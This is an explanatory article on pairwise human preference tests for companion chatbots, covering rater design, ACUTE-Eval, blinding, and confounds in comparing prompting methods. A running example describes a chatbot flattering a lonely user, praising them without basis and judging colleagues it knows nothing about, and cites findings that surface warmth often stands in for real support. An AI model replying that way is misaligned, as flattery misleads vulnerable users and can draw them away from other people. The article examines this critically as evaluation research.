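# Evaluating companion chatbot dialogue with pairwise human preference tests

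## Companion chatbots and why they are judged by comparison

People use companion chatbots for friendship, emotional support or an ongoing social relationship. Some are apps sold for that purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI. Many more are general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT that users confide in. Developers and researchers want to know which chatbots hold such conversations well, and which written instructions make a given chatbot better at them. To find out, they often run a pairwise preference test, in which a person sees two replies, or two whole conversations, from different chatbots and picks the better one.

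Surveys give very different counts of the people who use chatbots as companions, mostly because they ask different questions. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew surveyed 5,119 members of a randomly selected panel, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing oneself. A fifth of that group, or about 5% of adults who use the internet, had turned to a chatbot when lonely, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

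Most people with an AI companion seem to use a general-purpose model rather than a dedicated companion app. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed survey answers from 467 adults in the US and UK who talk to AI for social reasons. Of these, 74.9% named a general-purpose model as their companion, 19.7% named a dedicated app, and the rest named a chatbot inside a social media platform. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30, and found people using ChatGPT as an emotional confidant and Replika as a writing assistant. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) defines a companion by its relational purpose and the configuration that serves it, since companions and assistants increasingly run on the same software. Users do some of this configuration themselves. In the Elon survey, 28% had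 given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, and 16% had customised its personality.

### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can't grade a chatbot's reply to "I had an awful day" against an answer key, as they can its arithmetic. A friend might ask what happened, say sorry and offer a distraction, or suggest dinner and an early night, and any of these could be right depending on the person and the evening.

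For years the usual workaround was to borrow scores from machine translation. The best known, BLEU, counts the short runs of words that a chatbot's reply shares with a reference reply, usually the one a person gave in the original conversation. This is reasonable for translation, because two good translations of a sentence tend to overlap. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, showed that the assumption carries over badly to conversation. In their example, one speaker suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something active, while a model's reply agrees and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they have no words in common, so the model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

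The same researchers then checked the scores against human ratings. On conversations from Twitter, the best version of BLEU had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. ROUGE, a similar score from text summarisation, had a correlation of 0.12. Scores that compare the meanings of words rather than the words themselves had correlations a little over 0.2. On technical chat about the Ubuntu operating system, no score correlated reliably with the ratings. Disagreement among the human judges does not explain these results, because when Liu and colleagues split the judges into two random groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95. Length also distorted the scores. On Twitter, replies close to the reference in length got clearly higher BLEU scores, though the human judges rated them no differently from the others.

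The problem comes from relying on a reference reply, so better chatbots than the weak systems of 2016 do not solve it. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, Zhang and Traum (2026) give an example in which a reply contradicts its reference by changing only "Yes" to "No", yet scores 89 out of 100. A natural reply scored against a similar reference gets 3. On 20 test dialogues, their two human raters' scores correlated at 0.44 with each other, but at only 0.15 and 0.02 with BLEU. Twenty dialogues are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the results agree with the older and larger comparison.

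Researchers studying empathetic dialogue still use overlap scores as a supporting check. *EmoStance* (2026), which presents a method for controlling the emotional stance of replies, includes several and treats them as diagnostics rather than substitutes for human preference.

### Two replies to a lonely user

To see what a person has to weigh when judging replies, suppose a user writes, "I had an awful day. Everyone went to lunch without me again."

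One chatbot replies: "I'm so sorry. Honestly, it's their loss. You're thoughtful and funny and so easy to talk to, and anyone who can't see that doesn't deserve your company. You've always got me."

Another replies: "I'm so sorry. Being left out again sounds lonely. I can't tell what the others were thinking, and it may not have been about you. Is there someone you could ask to lunch tomorrow?"

Both replies are warm and about the same length. In the flattering reply, the chatbot judges colleagues it knows nothing about and gives praise it has little basis for. In the candid reply, it admits its ignorance and nudges the user towards other people.

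Specialists who write scoring guides tend to favour candour. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, rates balanced support on a scale that runs from unconditional side-taking at the bottom to replies that leave the person feeling understood and more open in how they see other people. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) built a test around a similar distinction in *CompanionBench* and used AI models to score 28 chatbots on it. The most common failure was surface warmth in place of real support. In one of their examples, a simulated user is frightened of getting married next year. She stops confiding after the warmest-sounding of three possible replies, which assures her that her fear is normal and that the couple will be very happy.

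In the Elon survey, 35% of users said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. Even so, someone who has just eaten alone may well prefer the flattering lunch reply.

### Ratings and choices

The simplest way to collect human opinions of these replies is to ask for a score from 1 to 5, but such scores can miss differences that people perceive. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, examined 3,608 conversations about movies between Amazon Alexa customers and Gunrock, the chatbot that won Amazon's 2018 Alexa Prize. After each conversation, the customer rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to talk to the chatbot again. Customers gave a five in 44% of cases, but an expert who reread 50 of these top-rated conversations gave 27 of them a four or less. Liang and colleagues also cite Amazon's observation that users who gave several conversations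 the same score still had a clear order of preference among them.

A second problem is that a score depends on the rater's own standard. A lenient rater might give the candid reply a 5 and the flattering reply a 4, while a strict rater might give them a 3 and a 2. Both prefer the candid reply by one point. But if the strict rater scores only the candid reply and the lenient rater scores only the flattering one, the flattering reply scores higher, 4 to 3. Randomly assigning a large number of raters will average out this effect, and having every rater score both replies can reduce it with fewer raters. Even then, each rater has to use the scale consistently throughout the session.

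Choosing the better of two replies requires less of a rater than scoring each one. The rater doesn't need a fixed idea of what a 4 is, and a lenient rater and a strict one can give the same answer. In 1927 the University of Chicago psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, in which he argued that people's impressions of a thing vary from one occasion to the next, and that how often they choose one thing over another shows how far apart the two lie on a scale. He applied this to things that have no physical measure, such as the seriousness of different crimes. Chatbot researchers have since adapted paired comparison in protocols such as ACUTE-Eval, in which raters compare whole conversations.

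Liang and colleagues tested pairwise choices on their own data. Two researchers with experience of conversational systems read about 400 pairs of the Alexa conversations and judged which one in each pair would make a user more likely to come back. Their choices contradicted the customers' scores in roughly a third of pairs. The contradiction rate was 45% where the customers' scores differed by one point, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 16% where they differed by four points. Some of the disagreement may come from the experience of taking part rather than from noise in the scores, because the researchers had only read the conversations. The result is good evidence that small gaps between individual scores mean little, but weaker evidence that the researchers' choices were correct.

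Pairwise choices show which of two replies raters prefer, but not whether either reply is any good. A flattering reply would probably beat "Cheer up, it's only lunch" nearly every time, but that result wouldn't show whether the flattering reply helps a lonely person. The share of choices a reply wins also doesn't measure how strongly raters prefer it. If every rater slightly prefers one reply, it wins 100% of the choices. Statistical tools such as the Bradley-Terry model can turn many choices among many chatbots into a strength for each, but those strengths are relative too, so the top-ranked chatbot can still be a poor companion.

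For this reason, some researchers collect both comparisons and scores. Zhang and Traum had raters rank three replies to each dialogue, one from a person and two from competing systems, and also score each reply from 1 to 5. The human reply ranked clearly first. The human replies averaged 3.85, while the two systems averaged 2.83 and 2.45, both below the middle of the scale. Comparing only the two systems would have identified the better one without showing that the raters thought little of either.

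### Setting up a fair comparison

In a preference test, the prompt is the text a model receives before it replies: instructions from the developer or user, any examples, and the conversation so far. The system under test is the model together with its prompt and settings, so one model with two different prompts counts as two systems. The same model could produce both lunch replies, the flattering one when instructed to make users feel good about themselves, and the candid one when instructed to be kind and to claim nothing it cannot know. The rater, who chooses between the replies, may be the user who had the conversation or someone who reads it afterwards.

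Raters should not know which system wrote which reply, because a familiar brand name, or the knowledge that one version is the new one, can sway them. Hiding this information is called blinding. Zhang and Traum removed the systems' names and shuffled the replies before anyone judged them. Raters may still recognise a system from the replies themselves. One of Zhang and Traum's two raters was also one of the paper's two authors, and a person who has spent months with a system may recognise its habits. Even a rater who has never used a chatbot can identify it if it mentions its own name, or may learn to spot it if it ends every message with the same emoji.

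The other routine precaution is to randomize the order of the replies. Some raters favor whichever reply comes first or appears on the left, especially when they are tired or see little difference. If 10% of raters always pick the left-hand reply and the other 90% are evenly divided, a flattering reply that is always on the left wins 55% of the choices (10% plus half of 90%), even though the raters who compared the two had no overall preference. Random order puts each reply on the left about half the time, which brings the result back to 50%.

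Randomizing the order of the replies does not make careless choices informative. If a tenth of raters chose carelessly and 70% of the rest preferred the candid reply, the careless raters would split evenly between the two replies and lower the measured figure to 68%. The computer also has to randomize the order separately for every rater and every pair, since a single draw for the whole experiment would leave one reply on the left throughout. Researchers who record the order can check for bias toward one side by counting how often raters chose the left-hand reply. Without such a bias, that share should be close to half.

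## What raters see and what they are asked

Two research teams can test the same pair of companion chatbots, both hiding the names and shuffling the order, and still find different winners. One team may show raters single replies while the other shows whole conversations. The raters may be the people who chatted or strangers who read the chats later. Raters may also pick one chatbot when asked which is better and the other when asked which they would like to talk to again.

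### Single replies or whole conversations

A turn-level comparison shows the rater a conversation so far and two possible next replies, such as the flattering and candid replies to the lonely user. Researchers still use this format for companion chatbots. In *MASCOT* (2026), which presents a companion system of several AI agents, 40 raters compared 200 pairs of replies to people in emotional situations. In *CounselPlex* (2026), five raters compared 20 pairs of spoken replies from two counselling models. Both models used the same synthetic voice so that raters could not choose by voice. In *G-Long* (2026), a study of chatbot memory, raters read four earlier sessions of a conversation and then compared replies for the fifth.

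Because both replies answer the same history, a consistent preference for one must come from the replies themselves, provided their order is random. The task is also quick, but it can't show anything that takes more than one reply to notice. "You've always got me" is kind to hear once, but a user who hears it every evening may find it hollow, or may stop calling friends. The candid chatbot could also fail later, by suggesting lunch with a colleague and then never asking how it went.

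A result can also depend heavily on which reply the researchers test. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, used a training simulation for negotiation skills in which a virtual character speaks a scripted line at each of 23 turns. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model wrote an alternative to every line. Then 38 raters, each covering about half of the turns, chose the line that fitted the conversation best.

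Raters chose the model's line less than half the time at 20 of the 23 turns, but its share ranged from 5% at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19. About 19 people judged each turn, so those shares correspond to roughly 1 rater at turn 12 and 13 at turn 19. A team that tested only one of these turns would have reported that the model writes either far worse than the scriptwriter (turn 12) or better (turn 19).

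The same raters also scored every line. Compared with the human lines, the model's score for overall quality fell by 0.029 points per turn on a five-point scale, or about 0.6 points from the first turn to the last. The raters' choices also shifted slightly away from the model, but that shift is well within chance (p = 0.504). So the study is better evidence that the winner depends on the turn than that people's preference for the model fades. The human raters saw only one scenario, though an AI judge given three more also favoured the human lines. The model was small, and the subject was professional training rather than companionship.

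A dialogue-level comparison shows the rater two whole conversations instead. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), raters read 175 pairs of conversations, two raters to a pair, and chose the system they thought the user would find more satisfying. Raters who read a whole conversation can notice that a chatbot repeats itself, contradicts itself or forgets what the user said. They also have far more to read, and their single choice doesn't show which reply decided it. The user's messages often differ between the two conversations as well, so a chatbot that happened to get the more talkative user may look like the better companion.

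### ACUTE-Eval

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) introduced the best-known procedure for comparing whole conversations. It aims to keep the simplicity of a choice while letting raters see faults that a single reply can't reveal, such as repetition, which was one of the most common faults of chatbots at the time.

Researchers start with a set of conversations between people and each chatbot, typically 100 per chatbot. A rater sees two of these side by side, one from each chatbot and often with different people. The chatbots' lines appear in colour and the people's lines in grey, because the rater should judge only the chatbots. The rater answers one question by choosing one of the two chatbots, cannot declare a tie, and can add a short reason. Each pair of conversations appears only once and each rater judges only a few pairs, which limits the influence of any one rater's taste.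 The researchers then count the choices and use a binomial test to check whether the result is further from an even split than chance would explain.

To catch careless raters, Li and colleagues had each rater first compare a conversation between two people with one between a person and a weak chatbot. They discarded answers from anyone who preferred the chatbot or never gave a reason for a choice. They also ran the test with the same chatbot on both sides, and the result was close to 50-50, as it should be.

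Before the main experiments, Li and colleagues tested 13 wordings of the question. For each wording, about 20 raters compared a hand-picked pair of conversations in which a person was clearly better than a weak chatbot, and the researchers measured agreement as the share of raters who gave the most common answer. "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" had 87.5% agreement, against 82.5% for "Which speaker is more engaging to talk to?" Agreement varied more among questions about interest. Asking which speaker was more boring had only 69.6% agreement. A longer version told raters to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, then asked which was more interesting, and had 86.7% agreement.

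Later researchers reused the wordings with the highest agreement, but the evidence for them is weak. With 20 raters, each person accounts for five percentage points, so the 17-point gap between the two questions about interest comes down to three or four people. High agreement also doesn't make a question the right one to ask, since raters would probably agree very well on which of two chatbots makes more spelling mistakes.

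Li and colleagues used ACUTE-Eval to compare a human speaker and four chatbots that discussed topics from Wikipedia, pairing each with every other. ACUTE-Eval showed a significant difference in engagingness for eight of the ten pairs, while the scores from an earlier study showed one for only six.

### Fixed histories, live chats and self-chats

A person or a program has to write the user's side of any conversation that raters read. With a fixed history, researchers take an existing conversation, stop it at some point and have each chatbot write the next line. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) describes a large version of this, in which several models each wrote a line for every turn of a set of human conversations. Raters compared each line with the one the person had written. As controls, the researchers included a reworded version of the human line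 and a random line. The reworded line got the highest marks and the random line got the lowest, which suggests that the raters were paying attention.

Fixed conversation histories make a test easy to repeat because later studies can reuse them. But they don't test how a chatbot continues from its own earlier replies. If a flattering reply would have led the user to complain about colleagues for an hour, a fixed history can't show it, because the user's next message doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

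In a live chat, a person talks freely with the chatbot. This comes closest to ordinary use, but it takes longer, and every conversation is different. Even a long session is short compared with a companion relationship. *RealCompanion* (2026) notes that the paper introducing CompanionBench acknowledges that 20 turns can't reach the depth of disclosure that develops over a longer relationship. *RealCompanion* instead uses messages that ten people sent to an AI companion over several months.

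The cheapest way to get whole conversations is self-chat, in which a chatbot plays both sides. Li and colleagues ran ACUTE-Eval on self-chats from seven chatbots and got the same ranking as from chats with people, with one exception. A Hugging Face chatbot won 55% of its comparisons with an older baseline when both talked to people, but only 26% in self-chats, because its conversations with itself quickly degenerated. The same chatbot had come first on automatic scores in a 2018 competition. Li and colleagues recommended self-chat for early experiments but advised caution about its results.

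More recent language models also have trouble sustaining a conversation with each other. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), pairs of models talked for up to 25 turns, and most of the conversations ended in a loop, with each model repeating the other's last line. One alternative is to have a separate model play the user, but *DialogueForge* (2025) found that models playing the human side became less human-like as conversations grew from 6 to 12 messages. The share of Llama-3.3-70B's conversations that passed as human fell by 44%. Newer models may stay convincing for longer. Still, the conversation doesn't leave a model playing a lonely user feeling better or worse, so its messages are a guess at what a lonely person would write.

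### Which method detects which difference

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five methods on the same chatbots. In one, the rater chatted live and chose between two chatbots' replies at every turn. Two others were forms of ACUTE-Eval, one using chats with people and the other self-chats. In the remaining two, the rater talked to a single chatbot, marked each reply as good or not, and gave a score from 1 to 5 at the end. All the live chats opened with "Hi!" and ran for six messages a side, and the human played an assigned persona.

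The main chatbot was BlenderBot, a Facebook system with 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Smith and colleagues compared it with three others, each different in one respect. One was the same model without a rule forcing it to write longer replies, one was a much smaller version with 90 million parameters, and one was trained on Reddit posts but not further trained on conversations. The table shows how often BlenderBot won when raters were asked which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation. For the two methods that used scores, the researchers drew scores at random for the two chatbots and counted how often BlenderBot's was higher.

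| What BlenderBot had over its rival | Choice at every turn | Choice between chats with people | Choice between self-chats | Mark at every turn | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer replies | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| More parameters | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Training on conversations | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

Raters noticed longer replies much more when they saw two chatbots side by side than when they saw one at a time. The benefit of training on conversations was clearest when raters chose between replies at every turn. Smith and colleagues suggest that the Reddit model's replies often made little sense in context, a problem that is obvious during a conversation but easier to miss when reading a finished one. No method showed much difference between the large and small models, though scores given at the end of a conversation separated them slightly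 better than the other methods did.

The columns aren't quite comparable. For the choices at every turn, Smith and colleagues dropped the first turn and counted each conversation as a win for the chatbot that won more of the remaining turns. This pushes the percentages away from 50%, much as a series of games favours the stronger team more than a single game does. Counting each turn separately lowers the 93% to 82%, which is still the best result for that comparison. For longer replies, it lowers the 74% to 67%, which widens the lead of the whole-conversation methods. Smith and colleagues also assumed that BlenderBot was the better chatbot, so a high figure shows that a method is sensitive, not that longer replies are better for anyone.

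Smith and colleagues dropped the first turn. BlenderBot did very badly on that turn against a smaller version of the model, apparently because it was less likely to answer "Hi!" with a greeting. A test of opening replies alone would have picked the wrong chatbot for a trivial reason.

The percentages from 2019 and 2022 are a poor guide to current chatbots, which seldom produce the nonsense that made some of these comparisons easy. The methods are less dated. The persona study still shows raters pairs of whole conversations with the systems' names hidden and the order shuffled, but it also lets them answer "About the same." *CounselPlex* offers a similar option and asks raters to explain every choice in writing. *G-Long* still requires raters to pick one of the two.

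### The person who chatted or a person who reads

A first-party rater judges a conversation they took part in, and a third-party rater judges someone else's. First-party raters know what they meant, what they left out and how each reply felt, all of which third-party raters have to guess. But several third-party raters can judge the same conversation, which lets researchers check whether they agree, and other teams can repeat the test later with new raters.

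In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) measured how closely ratings from people who chatted with a chatbot matched ratings from people who only read the conversation. They used 1,920 existing conversations with four chatbots built to be empathetic. In each, a person had acted out an assigned emotional situation for six turns, then rated the chatbot overall and on qualities such as empathy and politeness. New raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk read the same conversations and answered the same questions, with three readers for each task.

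The readers' ratings of individual conversations correlated only 0.32 with those of the people who had chatted. The readers also barely agreed with one another. Their chance-corrected agreement, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating. Ratings this inconsistent can't closely match any others, which probably explains part of the low correlation.

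The people who had chatted ranked the chatbots differently depending on whether the situation was happy or sad, but the readers' rankings showed no significant difference. When Svikhnushina and Pu compared average ratings for each chatbot instead of ratings for each conversation, the correlation rose to 0.97, so readers could tell which chatbots were good overall even if they judged individual conversations poorly.

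GPT-4, given detailed instructions, did better than the human readers, with a correlation of 0.59 for individual conversations. It may have been more consistent than paid strangers working through a long queue. The first-party data is limited too, because the people who chatted were role-playing someone else's bad experience. The study also collected ratings and rankings of four chatbots from around 2020 rather than pairwise choices.

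Readers also often disagree with writers about which emotions a post expresses. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), chance-corrected agreement between the emotions people said they had expressed in their own posts and the emotions readers saw in them ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. By contrast, *Ouvia* (2026) found almost no difference between the average scores people gave their own conversations through a speech translator and those replacement raters gave conversations they had only observed. An outsider can probably judge more easily whether a translation is usable than whether a reply is comforting. Average scores can also match when individual scores don't, as the results for the four empathetic chatbots show.

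The most direct warning for companion chatbots comes from *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (Garg, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes Carebot, a companion for people aged 18 to 25 who look after an ill relative or friend, made by further training the open model Gemma 3 on 9,500 synthetic conversations. Three well-being experts preferred Carebot's replies to the original model's, praising their warmth and practical advice, and an AI judge chose Carebot in 85% of the pairs where it reached a decision. But when 90 young caregivers tried the chatbots, half using each, those who used Carebot were more likely to describe its replies as too brief and too practical, with more advice than emotional support.

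The difference between the users' and outsiders' judgments has several possible explanations. The experts and the AI judge assessed single replies, while the caregivers had whole conversations. Each caregiver also used only one of the two chatbots, so none of them compared the two directly. The AI judge may also have been biased, because the same model, GLM 5.2, had generated Carebot's training conversations. The result shows that a clear win in a turn-level test with third-party raters may not hold among users, but it doesn't show which part of the test was responsible.

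### One message to both chatbots or two separate chats

When a person talks to two chatbots live, researchers can either send each message to both or set up two independent conversations. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, sends each message to both. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can continue the conversation before voting (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The French government's Compar:IA, the source of the votes in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), works similarly.

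Sending the same message to both chatbots keeps the user's side identical, so neither chatbot can win by getting an easier conversation. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) chose this design in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* because they worried that separate chats would diverge too much to compare.

When a user sends the same messages to two chatbots, the second message may fit only one of their replies. Suppose the lonely user reads both lunch replies and writes, "Maybe Priya. She's usually nice to me." Naming a colleague answers the candid chatbot, which asked whether there was someone to invite, but not the flattering chatbot, which said "You've always got me" and asked nothing. If the user writes "That's sweet, thank you" instead, the message fits the flattering reply but not the candid one, which contained no compliment. A considerate user might write something that fits both,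 such as "What should I do tomorrow?", but it may not be what the user would have said to either chatbot alone.

The gap tends to widen with every turn, as each chatbot builds on a different conversation while the user tries to keep both going. The user also reads both replies before writing, so a good question from one chatbot can improve the other's conversation. These effects matter much more for companions than for a single factual question, because getting the person to talk is a large part of what a good companion does.

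When raters chat with each chatbot separately, their messages respond to what that chatbot has said. For instance, in *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) had people exchange at least two turns with each of two chatbots before comparing them. This gives a chatbot credit for where it leads the conversation, but it also makes the comparison depend partly on luck. A user who has told one chatbot about an awful day may be calmer, or bored with the story, by the time they tell the other. Randomly assigning which chatbot goes first spreads this effect evenly between the two, and collecting many conversations averages out other chance differences.

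In the turn-by-turn method that Smith and colleagues tested, both chatbots reply to the same message, the user picks one reply, and only that reply goes into the history that both chatbots see next. This keeps the conversation coherent and lets the user write each message to a single partner. But a chatbot whose replies are rarely picked has to continue from the other chatbot's replies, so the test doesn't show what a whole conversation with it would be like. That chatbot may even look better than it is, because the other one has kept the conversation on track.

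### The question

Suppose the lonely user personally judges the two lunch replies. If asked which reply is better, they might choose the candid one because it is honest about what isn't known and suggests something to do. If asked which chatbot they would talk to again, they might choose the flattering one because it made them feel liked on a bad evening. "Which do you trust?" could favor the candid chatbot if they take it to mean "Which would tell me the truth?" or the flattering one if they take it to mean "Which is on my side?" A study that asked only one of these questions would report a clear winner, even though the user could sincerely give a different answer to another.

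People's choices can also conflict with their ratings in real studies. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked people to imagine painful situations, such as a parent's death, and to choose each time between a comforting message from a human and one from an AI. People chose the human more often, but when they chose the AI, they rated its messages as better and said the messages made them feel more heard. The messages were accurately labeled, and people chose the source before reading anything. A blind test would not have detected this preference for a human source, which could be important for a companion chatbot because its users know they are talking to an AI.

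Other evidence suggests that the wording matters less. When raters chose between two replies at every turn, Smith and colleagues found that BlenderBot's win rates hardly changed whether the question was about preference, humanness or interest. The gaps were larger for whole conversations. Against the Reddit model, BlenderBot won 70% of choices on preference but only 54% on which speaker sounded more human. Petrova and colleagues, using more recent models, found that some rankings changed considerably depending on which quality they asked about.

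Asking several questions and reporting each result separately is a safe approach. Participants in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) rated their satisfaction with a conversation and their desire to continue it. They also chose whether they would rather talk to a human stranger or an AI companion about a significant emotional experience in the future. *G-Long*, by contrast, had raters weigh fluency, engagingness and coherence together in a single choice. If one reply is warmer and the other refers correctly to the user's history, a single choice doesn't show which quality decided the rater's preference.

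Votes can also depend on whose preference raters are asked about. In ACUTE-Eval, raters choose which speaker they would rather talk to. In the persona study, they predict which reply the user would find satisfying. A rater who finds a flattering reply cloying might vote against it on the first question but for it on the second, if they expect the user to like it.

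## Comparing one prompting method with another

A developer who can't afford to train a model can still rewrite its prompt in an afternoon, so many preference tests compare the same model under two prompts. If only the prompt differs, any consistent preference must come from it. But in several recent human comparisons of companion dialogue, the researchers also changed the model's weights, its memory or the number of attempts at each reply.

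### Six ways to steer a model

Researchers have compared six main prompting methods for companion dialogue. The examples below show how a developer might use each one to prepare a model to talk with the lonely user whose colleagues went to lunch without them.

| Prompting method | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction | "Reply as a caring friend would." |
| Persona description | "You are Maya, a retired nurse with a dry sense of humour who listens more than she talks." |
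| Worked examples (few-shot) | "When someone had failed a driving test, a good reply was 'Oh no, after all that practice. What happened?' Reply in the same spirit." |
| Reasoning before replying (chain of thought) | "Before you reply, work out step by step what the user feels and wants. Show them only the reply." |
| Sampling several replies and selecting one | "Here are four possible replies. Pick the one most likely to make this user feel understood." |
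| Rules for using memories | "Mention an earlier conversation only if it helps with what the user is saying now." |

Developers often combine these methods. In few-shot chain of thought, for instance, the worked examples include the reasoning as well as the reply. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples.

A persona can improve some qualities of a reply and harm others. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) used an AI judge to compare replies from the same model with and without a persona, for six models. The persona replies won more often on expert depth and on following a procedure, but they won fewer than half of the comparisons on avoiding made-up content for every model. The tasks did not involve companionship, but a companion chatbot could have the same problem. For example, a model playing Maya might invent a story about a patient who also ate lunch alone.

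Chain of thought comes from mathematics and similar tasks, where a problem breaks into clear steps. Because comforting someone doesn't break into clear steps, *Chain-of-Conceptual-Thought Elicits Daily Conversation in Large Language Models* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method. Its prompt has the model write a short tag before each part of its reply to name an emotion, a strategy or a topic. For example, the model might write a tag for sadness before "That sounds lonely" and a tag for questioning before "What happened?"

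Sampling several replies also needs some adapting. The original method, self-consistency, has the model work through a problem several times and keeps the most common answer. Four replies to a lonely user have no most common answer, so a model or a scoring rule has to choose one, a step called reranking. In *EmoStance*, human raters compared the full system with a version that skipped reranking, and they preferred the full system in 68.1% of the judgments where they picked a winner. Because only the reranking differed, this is fairly direct evidence that selection can help, at least in that system. It also takes more computation, since the model has to write several replies for each one the user sees.

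### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot is a better companion when prompted to reason before replying than when given a plain instruction. They should run both prompts on the same version of the same model at about the same time. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. If the team collected the plain replies in March and the reasoned replies in May, an update in April could explain the whole difference.

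The sampling settings have to match as well, including temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each word is. Both prompting methods also need the same memories. If the model has a note that the user's colleague Priya is friendly only when it runs with the reasoning prompt, raters may prefer those replies because of the note rather than the reasoning.

Next, the team should test both prompts on the same user situations, so that neither has the advantage of getting people who are easier to comfort. The situations can differ when a model also writes the user's side. In *From Personas to Talks* (2025), ten students compared emotional-support conversations that a model had generated with and without persona traits. In one pair, the person seeking help opens the persona version by saying that they called their parents and felt good about sharing their feelings, but opens the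 other version with "Hi!" The two supporters then have different tasks, which makes it hard to tell whether one gives better support.

The team also needs several replies from each prompt, because a model's replies vary. Suppose that under either prompt, the model gives the lonely user a candid reply 60% of the time and a flattering reply 40% of the time. If the team draws one reply from each prompt, there is a 48% chance that one is candid and the other flattering. Raters who value candour would then pick a clear winner between two prompts with identical effects. Testing many situations averages out this luck in the overall result, but only repeated draws show whether a prompt reliably wins in a given situation. The team should choose at random which draws the raters see, because choosing the best ones would amount to sampling and selecting by hand.

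Few prompts work well the first time, so the team will probably read some replies and revise the wording. If they revise the reasoning prompt until it does well on 20 situations and then test it on the same 20, the result partly shows how well they fitted the prompt to those situations. Reporting the best of many prompts causes a similar problem, because the winner of many noisy comparisons usually wins partly by luck. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured this on classification tasks. In one task, the best of 36 prompts raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of comments by 1.9 points. If none of the 36 were really better than the original, the best would still show an average gain of 2.7 points by luck.

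The remedy is to choose the prompt wording on one set of situations and run the preference test on another. The plain instruction should get as much editing as the prompt it is compared with, since otherwise the test may mostly measure the difference in editing time.

### Reply length

Raters often prefer longer replies. For example, they preferred BlenderBot to a version that differed only in writing shorter replies. A new prompt can easily lengthen replies as a side effect. Gu and colleagues' comparison of prompting methods is one of the cleaner ones because they used the same base models and context for each method. Four human raters scored replies to people seeking emotional support. For all three models, they scored the tagging method higher than direct prompting, chain of thought, and two methods in which the model revises its own answer. But in a separate test of everyday conversation,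 the tagging method produced replies 44% longer than direct prompting did. If its replies were also longer in the human study, length could account for some of the higher scores.

The team should at least report the average reply length for each prompt. If the lengths differ, they can add a third prompt that gives the plain instruction and asks for replies as long as those from the reasoning prompt. If raters like these replies as much as the reasoned ones, the team can get the same benefit without the reasoning. Comparing only pairs of similar length is less reliable, because those pairs may come from unusual situations.

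A lonely user may want more than one sentence, in which case a prompt that leads the model to write three has improved the companion. The control shows whether simply asking for longer replies would have done the same.

Blinding takes an extra step when the methods' raw outputs look different. A model may write its reasoning above the reply, and Gu and colleagues' method leaves tags throughout the text. The team should remove both, as an app would before showing the reply to a user. Otherwise, the extra text can reveal which method was used, or lead raters to judge a companion by reasoning that its user would never see.

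### MASCOT's first human study

*MASCOT* uses human judges to compare its system with a prompting method, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompting. One of the system's agents comforts the user, one helps them think the problem through, and one celebrates good news. A director agent decides which one speaks next and what it should try to do.

The first human study had 40 raters and 200 pairs. Half of the pairs compared MASCOT with a group of agents that had the same roles and were prompted with few-shot chain of thought. The other half compared it with MultiAgentESC, an existing system for emotional support. The researchers hid the systems' names, randomised the order and had two raters judge each pair. Raters preferred MASCOT to few-shot chain of thought in 69% of 200 judgments, and to MultiAgentESC in 68.5% of another 200. Raters in a second human study also preferred MASCOT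 to few-shot chain of thought.

Few-shot chain of thought lost to MASCOT, which is a fine-tuned system rather than another prompt. MASCOT's developers had fine-tuned both the speaking agents and the director, changing the models' weights through further training. They rewarded the speaking agents for reasoning at length and then giving a final reply of under 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. Both methods therefore reason before replying, so the study doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning. The training may also have affected reply length. The researchers told raters not to choose on length alone, but raters may not know how much length influenced them.

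The choice of criteria may also have helped MASCOT. Raters judged the responses on five qualities, including empathetic support and consistency with the assigned role. MASCOT, unlike its rival, had been trained on the same five qualities. During development, an AI judge scored candidate replies on them, and the developers used those scores to train the speaking agents.

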